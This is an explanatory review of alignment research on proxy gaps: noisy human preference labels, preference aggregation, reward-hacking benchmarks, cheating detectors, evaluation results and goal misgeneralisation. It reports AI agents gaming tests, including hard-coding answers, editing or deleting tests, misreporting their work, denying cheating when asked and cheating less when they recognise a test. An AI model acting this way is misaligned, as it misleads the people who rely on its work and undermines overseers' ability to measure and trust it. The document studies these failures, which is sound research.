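Ratings of AI output vary a great deal between people. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between paired answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. If one answer in each pair were better, and the original and new raters chose it equally often and made independent mistakes, each group would have been right about 67 percent of the time, and about a third of the dataset's labels would be wrong.

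Some of this disagreement comes from people who don't hold a stable view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who had scored the same reply more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person scored a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first rater had no real opinion about a routine greeting, whereas the second might have seen the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

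In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. Across these pairs, 29 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

This inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike makes the combined verdict too permissive. They may be right, but part of the pattern could be an artefact of the scale, since a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.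 A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" would also pass every consistency test without measuring what the developer wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, and say it is still an open question whether filtering raters produces better reward models.

Wu's main experiment suggests that many raters don't keep track of which answer they chose. In a fifth of the trials, after a participant chose an answer, the next page presented the other answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed the swap 91 percent of the time, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the answer they had rejected for being "specific and accurate". The original choices may still have been sound, since people can forget a choice they made for good reasons.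 But the result does mean that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor check on quality.

Developers might not notice if many of the labels were wrong. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 10 percent lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved once 16 percent of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger. Errors did much more damage when they fell on close pairs, presumably the ones people find hardest to judge. Swapping half the labels left them with no information, and using a proxy trained on them to choose the best of 64 answers brought no improvement according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The proxy's own score still rose with the number of answers.

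The reward model trained on those uninformative labels still tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on the original labels. A reward model's bias toward length therefore does not always come from its raters. Raters do have such biases, though. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 studies in which people approved of flawed answers that were long, sounded assertive or agreed with them.

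Replacing people with AI judges creates other problems. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when explicitly pressured to change a choice they had made, the models typically did so about 91 percent of the time.

### When people want different things

Even careful and consistent raters may want different things from a system. RLHF normally fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from a single typical user. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how badly this can serve people on average. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. Users choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in the user's utilities. A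 higher β means that choices follow utility more reliably. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the worst possible population of users, assuming unlimited comparisons.

Suppose a cooking assistant can either list allergens with each recipe or leave them out. The list is worth 1 to the 19 percent of users who have allergies. The other 81 percent get nothing from it and find the shorter recipe slightly tidier, which is worth 0.1 to them. With β = 5, users with allergies choose the list 99.3 percent of the time, and the others choose the shorter recipe 62 percent of the time. Overall, users choose the shorter recipe in 50.5 percent of comparisons.

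RLHF gives the shorter recipe a slightly higher reward, so a policy with no limit on its KL divergence always produces it. Average utility is then 0.81 × 0.1, or 0.081. Always listing allergens would give 0.19, 2.3 times as much.

The comparisons understate how much the list matters to the people who need it. Their preference is ten times as strong as the others', but their choices are only four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 12), because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 percent of the time. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm that the shorter recipe wins 50.5 percent of them.

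Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. It approaches 1, meaning no loss, as β approaches zero. Noisier choices therefore cause less loss, because they reflect the strength of a preference more accurately.

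RLHF can do worse than this limit. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula, or about 6.4 when β is 5, if KL divergence is unrestricted, but it can grow exponentially with β under a restriction. A single set of scores cannot fit everyone's comparisons, so the reward model fits the frequently compared answers well and the rarely compared ones badly. If the KL restriction keeps the policy from moving to the frequently compared answers, the policy has to choose among the others using scores that may misrank them.

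Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the best possible guarantee under any KL limit. It trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against every other allowed policy, without first reducing everyone's preferences to one score per answer. But it would also leave out the allergens in the example, because the shorter recipe wins most comparisons. These bounds describe the worst possible populations, and nobody has shown that real users come close to them. The bounds also require utilities to be comparable between people, which is a substantial assumption about what welfare is.

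Developers could recover some of the missing information by asking the same person to make the same comparison many times. In the model, someone who chooses the shorter recipe 62 percent of the time has a weak preference, and someone who chooses the list 99 percent of the time has a strong one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for people who are weighing real considerations, but reject it for people who have no opinion or are responding to irrelevant details such as wording. These groups may be hard to tell apart using ratings alone.

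### Whether there is a settled objective to measure

All these studies treat ratings as an imperfect measure of preferences people already hold. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that on many questions people form a preference only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. The preferences that alignment aims to match would then shift, and asking about them would partly create them. The argument is strongest for contested or unfamiliar questions, such as how neutral an answer about politics should be, and much weaker for factual ones, such as whether a program runs or a recipe contains nuts.

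The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about what he calls value capture, in which people with rich and complicated values adopt a simplified metric that then distorts those values. For example, someone might start counting steps to become healthier and gradually come to care about the count itself. Value capture could undermine measurements of the proxy gap. If people learn to want what a system's metric rewards, asking them what they want will show the gap closing even though the system has not improved by their earlier standards.

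In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases, but points out that a distorted measure can still be useful when the real values are too complicated to measure. To identify when maximising a proxy makes things worse, Neth starts from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that full optimisation drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and adds a condition called Actual Balance. The condition holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. A university department that counts publications would meet the condition if its papers currently have some significance and no number of insignificant papers would be an improvement.

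This is a useful reply to doubts about whether a true objective exists, because the condition assumes very little about it. People only need to be able to say that certain outcomes would be worse than what they have now, which someone with confused or unstable opinions about most things could often do. They don't need exact utilities, or even a complete ranking of outcomes. The result concerns only the long run, though, and doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. It also can't be used to decide which of two decent answers is better, which is most of what raters are asked to judge.

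Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2024 that preferences are the wrong target even when people have them. They think an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. The flattery experiments make this view attractive because participants preferred the approving chatbot, even though most people would probably say that a good adviser sometimes tells them they are wrong. Neth's discussion of decision theory also lends some support. An AI system with perfectly consistent preferences could still pursue terrible ends, so consistency alone doesn't make preferences worth satisfying.

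Standards of this kind might also be more stable than ratings of individual answers, since people can discuss them in advance and at length. They still require a proxy, because someone has to judge whether each answer meets the standard. The participants who called a flattering chatbot objective were applying a reasonable standard of good advice, but they misjudged whether the chatbot met it.

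## Tests that compare an AI agent's visible score with its hidden one

Developers of coding agents rely heavily on automatic tests because people often misjudge long technical work. A coding agent is a language model that writes files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. Its proxy score is usually the share of tests its program passes. Researchers can keep some tests hidden from the agent and use the hidden pass rate as the reference measure. They can also write tests that no program could pass while following the instructions. Results from two benchmarks that use these designs conflict on whether more capable models game their tests more.

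### Hidden tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks. They ranged from a parser for a simple data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests checked several features together. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test might check that it can do both in a single query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference solution passed every test. *SpecBench* defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

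Researchers ran about 2,000 experiments with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several other companies' models. Nearly every model scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones.

The gap grew with the length of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of features, much as Wang and Huang argued about an agent's tools. But size explained only about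 a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and fewer than ten of the tasks were in the longest group. The slope also describes the worst runs, so it shouldn't be used to forecast a typical one.

Optimisation pressure also affected the gap. An outer search program chose which version of the code the agent would keep improving, often the one with the highest visible score. In one run of the C compiler task, the agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced a program that only reproduced memorised answers to the visible tests. The search selected this program, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Across all tasks, more search steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often widened.

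An earlier version of the study, which the paper includes as an appendix, measured this more directly. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers then checked whether a full training job ran faster. The share of tasks in which only the small program ran faster rose from 26 percent after 10 steps to 58 percent after 100. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because a real improvement to an operation that takes up little of the total time might not make the full job measurably faster.

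### What the gap contains

The program with memorised answers is a clear case of gaming, but Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare in the sample of programs they inspected. More often, features worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. They write that the agent behind the database program with the 65-point gap was not deliberately hacking.

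A gap between the visible and hidden scores can easily arise without gaming. Suppose an agent works honestly, fixes its program until every visible test passes, and ends up with features that each work on 90 percent of the inputs they might receive. If failures are independent, a hidden test that needs three features will pass 73 percent of the time, and one that needs six will pass 53 percent of the time. The gap would be 27 points in the first case and 47 in the second. It would also grow with task length if tests of larger programs involve more features.

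Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, with an established set of compiler tests as its target. Nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, but it still passed 97.8 percent of them and only 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but accepted. The tests used during its development covered only valid programs, so they missed this real failure to meet the specification. But the result also shows that SpecBench's two sets of tests can give different scores even for a system that nobody optimised against the visible ones. About half of the hidden tests came from the set that had guided the compiler's development, which probably made its gap smaller. Autonomous agents had a median gap of 55 points on the same task,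 so the difference between the two sets of tests probably accounts for only part of theirs.

Another experiment made the visible tests more like the hidden ones. If agents neglect combinations of features only because no visible test checks them, this should shrink the gap. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, which suggests that the agents couldn't make the features work together even when they had a reason to. The database result is also less precise than it looks, because that task has only 11 hidden tests and the 26-point drop amounts to about three of them.

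For someone who plans to use the program, the cause may not matter much, since a perfect visible score is misleading whether the agent gamed the tests or couldn't solve the task. It matters a great deal for predicting what happens as models improve, because more capable models should fail less often from inability but might game tests just as often.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a pass cannot be explained by a lack of ability. The tasks come from two established benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, which has real faults in open-source projects. A language model altered the tests to create the contradictions. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, as if a test required a function that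 doubles numbers to return 5 when given 2. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test expects a different answer from an existing test for the same input.

The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A pass means the agent broke its instructions, so the ideal score is zero. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that neither the original correct solution nor an unchanged program would pass the altered tests. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

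OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The agents had more tools in the SWE-bench runs, and within SWE-bench, models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easier, so these results don't establish that models cheat more on longer and more realistic work.

The prompt's wording had a very large effect on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5's rate was 92 percent under one of the loosest prompts and 1 percent under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping its code to pass. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable tasks. The effect was smaller on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where replacing the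 strict prompt with a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54 to 66 percent.

Other tests suggest that instructions against cheating can have little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces results from a 2025 test in which a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts under the original prompt. The rate was 70 percent when the prompt also asked the model not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. A cheating rate therefore describes a model with a particular prompt on particular tasks, and is hard to interpret as a fixed trait of the model.

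Cheating also fell when agents could end a conflicting SWE-bench task by asking for human help. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate across models from 33 to 38 percent and the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at the original tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored most of their performance but prevented only some forms of cheating.

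Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the passes on these tasks came from agents that corrected a faulty test. This broke an explicit instruction, but in ordinary work a developer might have wanted it. They also argue that cheating on solvable tasks is more worrying, because the agent has an honest alternative.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about capability

Zhong and colleagues found that models that did better on the original benchmarks generally cheated more on the impossible versions. The exception was Anthropic's models, where the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps.

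The disagreement is partly due to how inability affects each measure. In SpecBench, inability makes weaker models look worse. Visible scores were nearly the same for every model, so the gap was close to 100 minus the hidden score. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore show little more than that these models passed more of the hidden tests, which would be true even if no model gamed anything.

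In ImpossibleBench, inability makes weaker models look better. A pass proves a violation, but a failure could mean either that the agent followed its instructions or that it tried to cheat and didn't manage it. An invented example shows how this could reverse a comparison:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to cheat | 50% of tasks | 30% of tasks |
| Succeeds when it tries | 40% | 90% |
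| Measured violation rate | 20% | 27% |

The stronger model tries to cheat less often but has the higher violation rate. Differences in how often attempts succeed may also explain why easier tasks had more violations. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even an agent looking for a shortcut has to understand the code and the task first. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, so it isn't clear how much of the trend these differences explain.

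Models differ in training as well as capability, and training probably matters more than either benchmark's overall trend suggests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks that required tools and offered natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check. Some tasks stood alone, and others formed chains to imitate longer work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took one 13.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model with different training, did so 0.6 percent of the time. Capability alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between similar models.

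Gabor and colleagues similarly found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested, but did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that their set of problems was fixed. As models learn to solve those problems honestly, they have less reason to cheat on them, but they might still cheat on harder ones.

Rogero calls the overall record mixed. Besides the two benchmarks above, the review cites a report in which Cursor, a coding-tool company, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for the GPT models. In that report, an AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of software tasks and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites findings that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions.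 Rogero is more confident that cheating has become more sophisticated, but greater sophistication doesn't establish that cheating has become more frequent.

### Comparing detectors

If neither kind of score fully separates inability from gaming, researchers have to examine what the agent did. Gabor and colleagues tested three automatic ways to do this on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, giving agents access to the visible tests and many opportunities to cheat. They hid 30 percent of each problem's tests (up to ten), had AI judges read the final program, and checked whether the agent had changed the test files. A person then reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

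Unlike SpecBench, EvilGenie chooses its hidden tests at random from the same set as the visible ones. An honest attempt should therefore do about equally well on both, so a gap is better evidence of gaming than it is in SpecBench. Even so, of the 14 programs from Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacks and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which handle many inputs in a structured way but don't solve the general problem.

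Hidden tests also missed three heuristic solutions from Claude Code. These passed every visible and hidden test because the problem's tests were not varied enough to expose them. Checking for changes to the test files was no more reliable. Most of the flagged cases came from Gemini, which sometimes deleted a test file after writing a correct program, apparently to tidy up.

The AI judges did best. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-5 flagged one honest program and missed no known case of cheating, and two other models made no errors. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases among 308 programs, which is too few to rank the judges. The researchers also checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged, so a case that every method missed would probably have gone uncounted.

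Judges seem to do worse on larger programs. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to find the violations in ImpossibleBench, the models caught 86 to 89 percent on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. Some agents had given plausible reasons for doing what the faulty test required, such as compatibility with older software, and the judges accepted them. It isn't clear whether these agents were making excuses or had misunderstood the task. The result is discouraging because SpecBench's gaps are largest on long tasks, where people are also least able to read all the code.

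How often agents cheat also depends on whether the tests are fair. On the 145 problems with clear answers, Gabor and colleagues found that Codex hard-coded answers to the visible tests 0.7 percent of the time and Claude Code 2.1 percent. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers, Codex hard-coded answers to four (44 percent) and Claude Code to three (33 percent). In ImpossibleBench, the rates for the same models on comparable impossible tasks were about 0 and 5 percent. Gabor and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is plainly wrong.

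### What to divide by

A cheating rate also depends on its denominator. Gabor and colleagues report that 4.2 percent of Claude Code's programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Among only the programs that passed all the visible tests, the figure is 8.7 percent. Anthropic had published a figure of 5 percent for the same model on its own tasks but did not make clear which denominator it used. The two results might therefore be nearly equal or differ by almost a factor of two.

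In *Countdown-Code*, a study of how models learn to cheat in training, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a cheating rate should be calculated only over solutions that pass the visible tests. A solution that fails them has neither done the task nor obtained the reward dishonestly. If the denominator included every attempt, a model that failed every visible test would have a cheating rate of zero without having shown any honesty. They add that a solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is not necessarily gaming them, since ordinary mistakes have the same result. They therefore use an AI monitor to decide which solutions to count.

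Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and pass the visible tests four times by cheating. The first model also passes 76 times honestly, and the second six times. Both cheat on 4 percent of their attempts, but cheating accounts for 5 percent of the first model's passing solutions and 40 percent of the second's. A weaker model therefore looks much worse by Khalifa and colleagues' measure even if it cheats no more often.

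Their denominator, which counts only passing programs, suits a developer who has such a program and wants to know whether to trust it. It is less suitable for measuring a model's tendency to cheat, because it leaves out failed attempts. For example, Gabor and colleagues found that Claude Code sometimes hard-coded answers to a few tests and still failed others that it could see. Comparisons across models of different ability would ideally report the number of attempts, how many passed and how many a judge or person considered gaming, so that readers can calculate either rate.

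### Measuring capability when models cheat

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do without cheating. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

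METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. None of the three methods measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could have solved none of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved all of them. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than the rest. It also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

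An invented example shows why the results can differ so much. On ten tasks of about the same length, a model solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if those five tasks are left out, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50 percent time horizon by the first method and within it by the other two.

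METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based mostly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion may well be right, but METR's own main test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.

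The problem occurs across models and evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. All five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Evaluators therefore can't rely on asking a model how it got its result.

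The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended. An evaluator can therefore exclude a shortcut without deciding whether the agent knew it was cheating. NIST also notes that counting shortcuts as successes is unfair to models that follow the instructions more closely. Counting them as failures can also be unfair if the model could have solved the task without one, but it removes the reward for cheating.

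Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassured METR that OpenAI could notice misbehaviour. But METR warned that a large drop in obvious cheating in future models could mean that they had learned to avoid detection. A low measured rate is therefore good news only if the tests can still detect cheating.

### The newest models

The latest results do show much lower cheating rates for some companies' models. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest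 rates. The table also includes figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
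| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The range is too wide for chance to plausibly explain all of it, but small differences mean much less. Because the result is an average of 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4 percent. A developer would want to know whether the Claude models' 4.1 percent reflects a serious weakness in one kind of situation or a slight tendency to cheat in many.

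Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than those of the coding benchmarks. According to Faisal, it covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a proxy failure because free space increased while the users were worse off, but it could come from carelessness as easily as from an attempt to game a score. Gray Swan's rates therefore can't be compared directly with ImpossibleBench's or METR's.

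The company keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. The comparison also doesn't isolate capability, because the models come from different developers and differ in age, size and training. For example, Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but two models of the same generation differed by more than 10 points.

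In a TechRadar article on the findings, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks whether this is the end of reward hacking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 that gives a reason to doubt it. peralice took an environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to the prompt, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

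If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, a benchmark it recognises will underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in Gray Swan's scenarios. It used one environment and one added sentence, took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. The model might also have responded to the sentence as an instruction to behave well, much as GPT-5 responded to a stricter prompt in ImpossibleBench.

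Some of the improvement may still be real. Across a set of similar environments without the added line, peralice found an average cheating rate of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan gave both models the same score. But Fable 5.2 exploited a known weakness in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. In some of the other environments, it also misreported what its solution did, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdicts for false alarms.

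## Experiments on whether the gap carries over to new contexts

Most of the experiments so far measured the proxy gap on tasks like those the system had trained on. A small gap on those tasks is weak evidence about other settings, because two objectives can agree on every training case and disagree on later ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to label code from an engineer's judgments. Even if every training label is correct, a policy that gives the correct label and one that gives the label the engineer would choose fit the training data equally well, because they differ only on code that fools the engineer.

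The reward in this example contains no error, so the gap during training is zero. EPIC and STARC would not reveal the problem either, because they compare reward functions rather than what a policy has learned from them.

### Early demonstrations

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent still dodged obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it had a different objective.

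An agent that simply runs right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate can hide the problem. As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would get the coin if the coin were invisible to it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50 percent. The agent might have beaten the baseline only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

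More varied training made agents much more likely to seek the coin, even when it was placed at random in only 2 percent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level could find it anywhere in the level. A maze task required more variation. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions in training covered quite a large region.

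Developers also have to know what to vary in training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered, and a developer who had thought only about position would not have varied colour or shape.

Classifiers can also perform worse on data from new sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from the third, in Indiana. AUC is the chance that the network scores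 a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia.

The network reached the higher figure partly by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91 percent of the positive cases but only 20 percent of the negative ones, so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9 percent of X-rays from the two. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the pneumonia network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

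Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When they differed roughly tenfold, its score improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

Performance fell significantly in only three of the study's five main comparisons. Networks trained at a single hospital did not perform significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop. The labels were also imperfect because they came from radiologists' written reports rather than confirmed diagnoses, and software interpreted those reports at two of the three hospital systems.

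### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

During training, an automatic process called the grader scores a language model's outputs. Doing whatever the grader rewards is an unintended objective that fits the training data especially well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with this objective behaves exactly like one that follows the developers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers measured this by changing that belief and observing how the model's behaviour changed.

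Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers instead used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that present a claim as true.

They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer for-loops, which do the same job over several lines. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code for ordinary tasks. Their summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

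grader gap = rate(grader wants f, users want not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, users want f),

where f is a feature such as comprehensions and each rate is the share of that copy's programs with the feature. If the copies used comprehensions in 80 and 30 percent of programs, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with users.

The experiment requires the two parties to have conflicting preferences. In early trials, the documents covered only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions.

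Højmark and colleagues convert each rate r to its log-odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), before subtracting, so that they can combine results from different tasks. On this scale, the same change in percentage points counts for more when the rate is near 0 or 100 percent. A rise from 90 to 99 percent adds 2.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 50 to 59 percent adds only 0.4, although both are 9 percentage points.

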